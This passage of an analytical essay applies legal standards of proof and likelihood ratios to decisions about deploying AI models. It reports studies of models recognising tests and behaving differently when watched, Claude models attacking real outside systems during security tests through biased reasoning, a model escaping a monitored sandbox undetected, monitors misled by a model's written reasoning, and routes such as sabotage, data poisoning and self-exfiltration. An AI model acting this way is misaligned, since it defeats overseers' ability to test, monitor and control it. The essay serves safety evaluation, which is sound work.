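This argument comes from research on software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that people often require critical software to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. If engineers know only that a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run for another thousand. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about statistical testing of life-critical software, including software with several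 independently written versions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, described the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a test at once. At 20 minutes each, three million trials would take a million hours, or about six weeks with 1,000 copies running at once, so a developer might be able to run them all.

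It is much harder to make the trials representative. The formula applies only if the trials have the same mix of tasks, access and temptations as real use. If a model misbehaves only when it is confident nobody is watching, it will almost never fail in a trial where it suspects it is being watched. The developer also has to notice every failure and start counting again after any retraining that could change the model's behaviour.

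### What evaluation awareness does to the ratio

Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the episodes of one test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified 72% and said so in 11%. Counting how often a model mentions a test can therefore badly underestimate how often it recognises one.

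Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model linked signs of awareness to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

The table below applies these rates to the test that a misaligned model passes 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it's being tested. The figures are for the worst case, in which a misaligned model that recognises a test always behaves like an aligned one.

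| Share of tests recognised | Misaligned model's pass rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Independent passes needed for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.95 | 3 |
| 43% | 54% | 1.83 | 7 |
| 80% | 83% | 1.19 | 23 |
| 96% | 96% | 1.03 | 123 |

These rows are only illustrations, because the studies measured different things. A model may consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is, and it may have the same suspicion during real work. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of real tasks, it could hardly use that suspicion to behave well only in tests.

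A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens the evidence only if it changes the model's behaviour. cheema calls a model "evaluation invariant" to the extent that it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how common this awareness is in Mythos 5.2 without estimating how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

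Experimenters can estimate the effect of a model's awareness of testing by adding or removing that awareness. In peralice's experiment with a line about a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. If an honest model would pass 99% of the time, a pass favours honesty over these cheating habits by a likelihood ratio of 1.5 without the line and 1.06 with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line only reduced cheating from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but the method gives evaluators a number they can use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments with the same pattern, in which covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of testing and decreased when they added it.

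If a developer has run such an experiment, it should use the pass rate with awareness suppressed as its guide to real use. Otherwise, it should assume the ratio for its tests is close to 1.

### Incidents as evidence

A serious incident can be strong evidence of misalignment even if misaligned models rarely cause one. Kaplow gives an example of evidence that appears in 1 in 100 harmful cases and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. An incident with that ratio would raise the reviewers' estimate of the probability of misalignment from 5% to about 34%. It is therefore a poor defence to argue that even a misaligned model would almost never cause the incident, and the developer has to show that an aligned model might have caused it too.

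Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a developer can investigate ambiguous evidence of alignment. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but had mistakenly left it open.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. About 98% of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach the internet, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a valid failure rate.

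In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It tested the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, by returning to points in the transcript, changing the evidence the model saw, and letting the model continue. Three explanations of the model's behaviour predict different results in this test.

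| Explanation | After hints that the systems are real | After a plain statement that they are real |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Acts harmfully less often | Stops |
| Indifference to real harm | No change | No change |
| Biased reasoning in favour of finishing the task | Little change, because it explains the hints away | Stops |
| *What Anthropic observed* | No clear change | Stopped its original plan |

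Shortly before the model committed to a harmful plan, the hints raised from about 11% to 88% the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real. It still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of runs, which would be surprising if it had made an honest mistake. When told plainly that the system was real, the model always dropped the original plan, which would be surprising if it were indifferent. However, in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

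Both results are what we would expect from biased reasoning, and another experiment supports that explanation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the pieces of evidence from the incident one at a time, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about roughly 1% of them.

These results support the biased-reasoning explanation fairly strongly, but less strongly than if Anthropic had written down the predictions before reading the transcripts, since an explanation chosen to fit an incident will usually fit it. Anthropic also points out that the model may have continued misbehaving partly because the earlier part of each transcript already showed it doing so.

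The same method produced a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model engaged the target, from 69% of runs to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's belief about permission therefore explains its behaviour much better than any belief about a simulation.

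The explanation matters for the coding agent because an honest mistake about a confusing test would have revealed little about Mythos 5's ordinary work, while biased reasoning could appear in any task the model can't finish within the rules. When Anthropic gave models ordinary coding and data tasks that they couldn't complete inside a simulated security boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, and a later model, Mythos 5.1, never did. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

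Anthropic's audit before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. That is only one case, but it is direct evidence that a model with this fault could pass the audit. Anthropic has since built a simulation of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Even these results are ambiguous, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that the situation was fake.

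Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Raising the estimate was clearly right, but without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was raised enough.

### Which kinds of evidence separate the hypotheses

Behavioural tests are good at detecting misalignment that a model doesn't hide. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. A model it had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and none of its production models did. One clean run therefore favours the hypothesis that a model behaves like the production models rather than the cheating one by about 1.6 to 1, and nine independent clean runs favour it by about 74 to 1. That would be enough evidence for the coding agent if every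 misaligned model behaved like the cheating one, but a model that was hiding its aims might pass the test every time.

Training history has the advantage that a model can't change how its developer trained it. But developers don't yet know which parts of the history matter. Anthropic searched for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Mild forms of this reasoning appeared in about 2.0% of the model's late training episodes, compared with 2.7% for Opus 5 and 2.5% for Mythos 5.1, which behaved much better in the simulations. Using this rate to predict which model was most dangerous would have given the wrong answer.

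Training evidence becomes more useful when a developer changes one thing and measures the effect. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. This is reason to expect better behaviour from models with that training, though the result covers only a fault Anthropic already knew to look for.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle separate the hypotheses best, because a model may be able to control its behaviour but not its internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in ordinary language. At 19% of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. But the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and the figure means little unless Anthropic knows how often the same signal appears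 in a sincere model.

A second tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of the positions in sentences where the model described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Taken at face value, these rates give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. Researchers could measure the tools' error rates on models they have secretly trained to deceive, as *Affirmative safety* suggests.

Asking the model is easier, but its answers depend on how someone asks. Mythos 5 normally admitted in 13% of answers that its actions might cause real harm. This rose to 27% when the question came with a promise that its operators would not read the reply.

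A record of real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but a clean record is weak evidence unless the developer would have noticed misbehaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the company hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%. A clean record is also evidence mainly about how the model behaves with the access it had at the time. A year of good behaviour as a chat assistant is weak evidence about how a model would behave with an employee's access, since a patient misaligned model would have had little to gain by misbehaving earlier.

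Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers four lines of evidence on whether a model has severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and separately based on its alignment assessment. It reaches "somewhat unlikely" from experiments with deliberately bad training, and again from the training actually used. Taking all four together, it concludes "very unlikely". This stronger conclusion is justified only if the lines of evidence would not all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason is a sudden change in larger models, which the report lists as a limitation and which could make both earlier models and small experiments misleading.

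### Whether evidence weakens as capability grows

There are good reasons to think that evidence from tests and monitoring is getting weaker. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, and warned in its summary that much of today's oversight depends on conditions likely to erode without intervention. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of these conditions were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

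Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes down, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes.

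UK AISI also had models try to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with fewer than 15% for earlier models. If a misaligned model makes one such attempt and has a 45% chance of going unnoticed, a log with no alarms is at most 2.2 times as likely to come from an aligned model as from a misaligned one, given equal prior odds. With a 15% chance, the limit would be 6.7 times. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes, so the experiment is better evidence about its ability to escape than about its inclination to do so.

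Higher stakes would make this worse, because moving from the coding agent to the research director multiplies the required likelihood ratio by 100. If a misaligned model recognised none of the tests in the table above, the number of independent passes needed would rise only from three to six. If it recognised 96% of them, the number would rise from 123 to 265, and probably no one could design 265 tests without a shared blind spot.

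But none of this follows from capability alone. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 in many areas and behaved much better in Anthropic's simulations, though this may be partly because it recognised them as simulations. More capable models also help developers look for evidence, as when Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. In UK AISI's experiment, monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

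Passing an ordinary behavioural test is probably becoming weaker evidence of alignment. A developer should therefore concentrate on measuring how its model behaves when the model doesn't suspect a test, and how often its monitors and interpretability tools miss models known to be misaligned.

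## Objections to probability as the test of proof

The rules so far turn evidence into a probability of alignment and compare it with a threshold. The equivalent view of trials, legal probabilism, holds that a standard of proof is a minimum probability, and that evidence is enough if it makes the claim at least that probable. Many philosophers of law reject this view, mainly because of a set of imaginary cases known as the proof paradoxes.

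### High probability without proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes three of these cases.

- *The gatecrashers* (L. Jonathan Cohen, 1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets and sue one spectator at random. The chance that this person didn't pay is 50.1%.
- *The blue bus* (Laurence Tribe, 1971). A bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, and nobody else sees it. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town.
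- *The prison yard* (Charles Nesson, 1979). Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack and kill a guard, and one takes no part. Nobody can tell which one, so each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty.

The first two probabilities are above the 50% that civil cases require, and the third is above the 91% that Blackstone's ratio implies for criminal cases. Yet most people think the court should not find against the spectator, the company or the prisoner.

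Real courts have taken the same view. In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car and drove off. Only Rapid Transit ran a bus line on that street, so the bus was probably theirs. The state's highest court accepted that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favour the driver, but ruled that this wasn't enough to prove the case.

Courts may reject statistical evidence but accept other evidence that is no more reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two pieces of evidence that a bus belonged to a particular company. One is that the company owns 70% of the buses, and the other is the word of an eyewitness who identifies buses correctly 70% of the time. A court would normally accept the eyewitness's word but not the market share, although the risk of a mistake is the same.

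Suppose that 999 of the last 1,000 AI models were harmless, and a developer proposes to release a new model as a chat assistant without testing it. If that record makes the new model 99.9% likely to be aligned, this probability is well above the chat assistant's threshold of 0.909, so under the formula the developer should release it.

Under the formula, the developer should go ahead even if the model fails the earlier test, which aligned models pass 99% of the time and misaligned ones pass 20% of the time. A failure would reduce the probability of alignment from 99.9% to about 93%, which is still above the threshold. No result could change the decision, so the formula implies that the test is a waste of time.

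The formula gives a more sensible answer for the coding agent, whose threshold is almost exactly 0.999. Deploying it untested has an expected value of about zero, while testing it first and deploying only if it passes is worth about 0.79B, ignoring the time the test takes. So decision theory can explain why a developer should test a coding agent, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with releasing an untested chat assistant.

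### Evidence that would have been different

Enoch and colleagues approach the paradoxes through lotteries. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets in a lottery that has already been drawn, but you haven't heard the result. You have almost certainly lost, but you don't know that you have. If you then read the winning numbers in a newspaper and yours aren't there, you do know, even if misprints are common enough that you still have a one in a million chance of being wrong. The difference is that if you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your number, but the odds of the lottery would have been the same. Enoch and colleagues call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false.

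Sensitivity requires evidence that would probably have come out differently if the new model were misaligned, such as the model's behaviour when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested. The record of 1,000 earlier models does not meet this requirement, because it would be the same whether or not the new model was misaligned. A test that a misaligned model would recognise and pass does not meet it either.

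Smith objects in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that courts can't use sensitivity as a standard. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that one of them paid. Joe is one of the 100. If Joe is a thief who would otherwise have gone home with nothing, the evidence against him is sensitive, because without the theft nobody would have seen him with a television. If Joe is the customer who paid, the evidence is insensitive. The court would therefore have to know whether Joe is guilty before it could tell whether the evidence is sensitive.

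AI developers can partly avoid this problem by running the test on models they deliberately trained to be misaligned, but models that become misaligned by accident may behave differently.

Smith's own proposal is *normic support*. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If an eyewitness says the bus was blue but it was red, there must be some reason, such as a lie or a hallucination. If 90% of the buses are blue and this one was red, there is nothing to explain. Similarly, if one model in 1,000 is harmful, a new model could be harmful just by bad luck. If researchers had studied the new model's internal reasoning and found no deception, but the model was deceptive, that would need an explanation, such as a fault in their tools.

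That gives little assurance when the explanation is common, such as a misaligned model recognising the test. Smith accepts that evidence can give a claim normic support and still leave it fairly improbable. For example, so many things can distort an eyewitness's memory that one of them may well have done so. He takes this as a reason to keep a probability threshold as well.

Requiring normic support may also rule out too much evidence. Suppose police search a DNA database and find one match to a crime scene, with no other evidence against the person. Smith thinks the match probably fails his standard, since an innocent person could match by chance. Di Bello replies in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if so, virtually no other evidence used at trial would pass. Large-scale testing of AI models seems to face the same difficulty. Three million trials without a failure, on a random sample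 of real tasks, would be excellent evidence that a model rarely fails, and it would be a mistake to reject that evidence just because a less reliable model could in principle pass them by luck.

### Knowledge and incentives

Another proposal is that proof requires knowledge. The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks that a belief about a probability can be knowledge, so a civil court would need to know that the claim is more likely true than not. A developer would have to know that its coding agent is at least 99.9% likely to be aligned, but not that it is aligned. The developer doesn't know this if its evaluators' estimates range from 98% to 99.95%.

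Enoch and colleagues doubt that the law should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. System A requires courts to know that a defendant is guilty before convicting, while System B allows less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose B, and the same choice seems right for AI. A developer that relies on statistics and releases one misaligned model in 1,000 is safer than one that understands its models better but releases one misaligned model in 100.

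They still think courts have a practical reason to distrust statistics. Suppose John is standing outside a stadium where 98% of the crowd got in without paying. If courts convict on that figure alone, they will convict John whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one.

An AI developer has little incentive to spend money on alignment if the industry's good record is enough to clear its model for deployment. This is probably the best of these arguments for requiring evidence about each model, because it doesn't depend on a theory of knowledge.

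### What the evidence leaves open

The philosopher Georgi Gardiner argues that proof means ruling out every relevant way of being wrong, and that a possibility can be relevant without being probable. A developer would have to rule out, for instance, that its model passed its tests only because it recognised them, that it would behave worse with more access, and that someone had tampered with its training data, and the record of earlier models doesn't rule out any of these.

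It is hard to say which possibilities are relevant, because a critic can always think of another. One workable rule is to include any possibility that has occurred in a comparable model or for which a reviewer can describe a specific mechanism. Under this rule, every developer would have had to consider biased reasoning about simulations once Anthropic had found it in Mythos 5.

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from its weight, which is the amount of relevant evidence. An estimate of 99% has less weight after an afternoon's work than after a year's investigation. Cohen, who devised the gatecrasher example, also objected that probability treats ignorance as evidence. If a vague rumour is the only sign that a suspect spent the night in a bar, we might say there is a 10% probability that he did. We must then say there is a 90% probability that he was somewhere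 else, although the rumour is no evidence for that.

The legal scholar Dale Nance argues that a verdict should rest on all the evidence one would expect from a conscientious investigation. This requirement doesn't solve the prison yard case, where there is no more evidence to find. But a developer can nearly always find more, because it has the model and can test it. If it releases the model untested, the obvious fault is that it didn't look for evidence it could have found.

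A related proposal requires a high probability to be robust as well, so that new evidence wouldn't easily overturn it. *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown* (2023) finds difficulties with this requirement. One problem is that some possible discovery could overturn almost any estimate. A developer therefore still has to decide when the benefits of further testing no longer outweigh the drawbacks of delay.

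The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that courts compare explanations rather than measure probabilities. Biedermann, Caruso and Kotsoglou explain in *Decision Theory, Relative Plausibility and the Criminal Standard of Proof* that, on this view, the side with the better explanation of the evidence wins a civil case. In a criminal case, the prosecution needs a plausible explanation, and it still loses if there is any plausible explanation on which the defendant is innocent.

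Suppose a coding agent passes all its tests but sometimes writes that it might be in a test. Alignment might be the best explanation for why it passed, which would satisfy the civil version. The criminal version would block deployment as long as it was plausible that the agent was misaligned and had recognised the tests. That level of strictness seems about right for a coding agent but too high for a chat assistant.

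Nance objects that Allen and Pardo's theory doesn't specify how strong a doubt must be to be reasonable, and that calling the rival explanation "plausible" doesn't help. Biedermann and colleagues think the theory is compatible with decision theory, because deciding whether an explanation is plausible enough is itself a decision under uncertainty. If they are right, the theory still contains thresholds, which Allen and Pardo leave unstated.

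### The case for probability

According to Ross, it is "heretical" in recent philosophy to say that the Blue Bus company should have to pay. But Hedden and Colyvan (2019), in *Legal Probabilism*, offer a qualified defence of probabilism, the view that legal standards of proof are best understood in terms of probability. They point out that thresholds can vary with the costs and benefits of each case, so nobody has to apply them mechanically. They also suspect that we would react differently to statistics in more realistic cases. Other defenders think the preference for eyewitnesses is simply a bias, since eyewitnesses are often wrong.

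Probability also helps people avoid contradicting themselves. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a mathematician and an English judge, defend it for this reason, although they don't think it is sufficient or even necessary for good fact-finding.

Suppose a plaintiff has to prove two independent claims and shows that each is 70% likely. Each meets the civil standard, but the chance that both are true is only 49%. Common law courts seem to let such a plaintiff win, and Cohen thought this counted against probabilism. For AI, the way risk adds up across claims is a good reason to keep probabilism. If the argument for deploying a coding agent needs ten independent claims to be true, and each is 99.9% likely, the chance that all ten are true is about 99.0%. Reviewers who approved the claims one at a time would accept about ten times the risk they intended.

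A probabilist can also deny that the untested model is 99.9% likely to be aligned. The paradoxes leave no room for dispute about the probabilities, as *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes* notes, but real cases usually leave plenty. Charles Shonubi was arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his body. To estimate how much he had smuggled on seven earlier trips, the prosecution used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. But Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and data on toll collectors would presumably have given a much lower figure.

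A new AI model likewise belongs to several groups. It is one of 1,001 models, but it may also be one of 11 that can work unsupervised for a day. If two of the other ten have caused serious incidents, the estimated chance that the new model is harmless, based on that group, is 80%, not 99.9%. The philosopher James Franklin recommends using the group that shares every feature relevant to the outcome. For a very advanced model, that group may contain only the model itself, so the developer has to test it.

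Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just Probabilities*, reaches a compatible conclusion about law. He thinks that standards of proof are probability thresholds, but that working out the probabilities takes causal reasoning as well as statistics.

### Blaming a person and clearing a machine

The paradoxes are persuasive largely because a verdict can wrong a person. Smith thinks that merely believing Joe is a thief, because 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen, would do him an injustice even if he never found out. Holding back an AI model doesn't wrong anyone in this way. If seven of ten closely related models had attacked real computer systems, few people would call it unfair for a developer to shelve the next one without testing it. Users would lose any benefits the model might have brought, but B already includes these.

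Clearing a model is also more like acquitting someone than convicting them. Nobody would object if a court acquitted a prisoner because 99 of the 100 prisoners in the yard were innocent. And people often rely on bare statistics for their own safety, for example when they board a plane knowing only that crashes are rare. Enoch and colleagues suggest that people may not be suspicious of statistics in some decisions about precautions against harm. The intuition that courts shouldn't convict people on statistics alone is therefore weak evidence that developers shouldn't clear models that way.

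However, engineers' inspections are part of the reason planes rarely crash. Similarly, the 999 harmless models may have been harmless partly because their developers tested them and fixed the problems they found. If so, we can infer little from their record about models that nobody tests.

People harmed by an untested model would also have a fair complaint that the developer could easily have tested it and didn't. A high probability of safety wouldn't fully answer this complaint, because it is about carelessness. The complaint supports a duty to run the tests available at a reasonable cost, but not a duty to know that the model is aligned.

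### Numbers that crowd out other evidence

Even if probability is the right measure in theory, people may use it badly. In a Los Angeles robbery trial in the 1960s, witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. The prosecutor assumed a frequency for each feature, multiplied the frequencies together, and told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would have all the features. He had no evidence for the frequencies, and the features weren't independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968.

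Tribe warned in 1971 that using numbers in court would lead people to neglect whatever they couldn't quantify. He feared that jurors, impressed by "the persuasive force of formulas and the precision of decimal points", would see their role as mechanical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that this is a reason to make jurors more numerate, not to give up thresholds.

For AI, that answer is only partly convincing. Better numeracy would help reviewers notice an invented frequency, but it wouldn't put missing evidence into the calculation. An engineer's suspicion that the model's excuses are too neat is harder to fit into a formula than a 99.7% pass rate, even though the suspicion may be more informative. Reviewers could reduce this problem by writing down such concerns before they see the overall figure, then explaining how each one affected their estimate.

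### Estimates that land just below the line

People also adjust their standards to suit the evidence. Scurich (2012), in *The Dynamics of Reasonable Doubt*, ran three studies with mock jurors. The probability of guilt they implicitly required for conviction fell when a piece of evidence made guilt more likely and rose when it made guilt less likely. Close cases therefore seemed clearer than they were, and jurors whose thresholds moved further were more confident in their verdicts.

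A developer can prevent this by fixing its threshold before testing begins, but then there is pressure to adjust the estimate instead. Suppose a company will accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, and its team multiplies five uncertain factors and gets 2 in 10,000. Reducing each factor by 13% would halve the result and allow the company to deploy the model. The team could easily defend each change without lying.

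The philosopher Larry Laudan criticised "beyond a reasonable doubt" for a related reason. Dei Vecchi explains in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* that Laudan wanted a standard to specify how strong the evidence must be, rather than how confident the jurors must feel. Dei Vecchi doubts that anyone can specify this without also judging the practical consequences. But naming the evidence still makes an estimate harder to manipulate, because it is easier to skew a probability than to claim that a model passed a test it failed.

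### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a further problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about catastrophic risks such as those some people feared from particle colliders. When an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter much more than the risk it states. The total risk is

(risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

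Suppose a developer argues that the risk is one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.000101. That is roughly one in ten thousand, a hundred times the stated risk.

Almost all of this risk comes from the possible flaw. If the developer refined its argument until the stated risk was one in a billion, the total risk would still be about one in ten thousand. Halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total, so the developer should put its effort into finding mistakes.

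This can reverse the decision for the research director, whose threshold allows a chance of misalignment of about 1 in 100,000. A stated chance of one in a million is a tenth of that, but the total chance, which includes the possibility that the argument is flawed, is ten times the threshold. The chance of a flaw would have to be below about 0.09% to meet the threshold. Even 1% seems optimistic for arguments about AI risk, given METR's finding that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

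The risk if the argument is flawed should be the reviewers' estimate without the argument, not the worst case, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If that estimate is a 5% chance of misalignment, the total risk in this example would be about 1 in 2,000.

This objection is to treating a risk model's output as the final probability, not to probability itself, since correcting that output is also a probability calculation. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, an error that more precise arithmetic wouldn't have fixed.

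### A two-part standard

Supporters and critics of probabilism could both accept a standard with two requirements:

1. The probability of alignment is above the threshold for the proposed use, after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong.
2. The evidence includes tests of this particular model that a misaligned model would probably fail, and it addresses each relevant way the conclusion could be wrong.

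The second requirement guarantees critics that statistics about other models will never be enough. Probabilists can accept it because it makes estimates harder to manipulate and gives developers a reason to work on alignment. It also prevents developers from releasing a chat assistant untested or ignoring a failed test. The first requirement prevents reviewers from approving a model because of one impressive test when the overall risk is still too high. As Smith points out, adding a requirement like the second to a probability threshold never makes a verdict easier to obtain.

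The standard will sometimes delay a deployment that was worth making. If the chat assistant is 99.9% likely to be aligned, releasing it now has an expected value of about 0.99B. If testing takes a quarter of the waiting period that B measures, the developer loses about a quarter of that value. About 1% of aligned models will also fail the test and have to wait until the failure is explained. A company that updates its models every week would face these delays repeatedly, unless it could show that evidence about the previous version still applied.

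If models came to recognise nearly every test, there might be no test that a misaligned model would probably fail. In that case, the second requirement, applied strictly, would block every new model, including chat assistants that were very likely to be safe. A developer could reasonably relax it for the lowest tier and accept tests that catch only misalignment the model doesn't hide. For a coding agent or a research director, hidden misalignment is the main danger, so the developer should keep the requirement and accept the delay.

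## Writing and reviewing the case for deployment

To apply a standard of proof, a decision-maker needs the developer's evidence and reasoning in a form that other people can check. Engineers use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that engineers now also write safety cases for cars, healthcare systems and high-rise buildings.

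### The parts of a safety case

A safety case needs an objective, a scope, evidence and an argument. For the coding agent, they could be as follows:

- *Objective.* The developer must show that the agent is at least 99.9% likely to be aligned. Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable before anyone can write the case.
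- *Scope.* The case covers one version of the model, with a stated level of access, for stated users and a stated period.
- *Evidence.* The developer supplies test results, logs and training records, including the unfavourable ones.
- *Argument.* The developer explains why this evidence supports the objective. "The agent passed 200 tests" is evidence. "A misaligned agent would have failed some of them, because it could not tell them from real work" is part of an argument.

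Developers can easily leave out the reasoning that connects the evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence without that reasoning. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main goal at the top, smaller goals below it and evidence at the bottom. The diagram makes such gaps easier to see.

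A reviewer can start by finding the claim that most affects the estimated risk, for example by supposing that each claim in turn is false and seeing how far the estimate rises. The reviewer then asks what would count against that claim or undermine the evidence for it. A log in which the agent weakened its monitoring software would be direct evidence against its alignment. If every test contained an implausible email address, passing them would be only weak evidence of alignment, because the agent could have recognized that it was being tested, but this would not show that the agent was misaligned.

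The reviewer also checks that the conclusion is no stronger than the argument's weakest necessary step. Suppose the argument works only if the tests resembled real work, the agent did not recognise them as tests, and nobody has changed the agent's access since. If the reviewer is 99% sure of each of the first and last steps but only 80% sure of the second, the argument is at most 80% likely to be sound.

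This limit applies only to steps that the argument needs. If either of two lines of evidence would be enough by itself, a flaw in one doesn't weaken the other.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long, which shows how much work such a review can take. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic assesses whether a model might deliberately use its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that leads to catastrophe. It lists eight ways this could happen, such as the model sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company.

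The argument has eight main claims.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Models have unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Low |
| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
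| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

Covert capabilities are abilities to deliberately evade oversight, such as planning sabotage without leaving signs of it. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across many kinds of input, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for developers to miss.

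Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown and context-dependent. For each kind, the risk is

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that this formula is true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in it. The formula is still useful for finding the claim that the case depends on most. The table below uses invented numbers, with harm measured as the chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes.

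| Kind of misalignment | Risk if Claim 1 is true | Risk if Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
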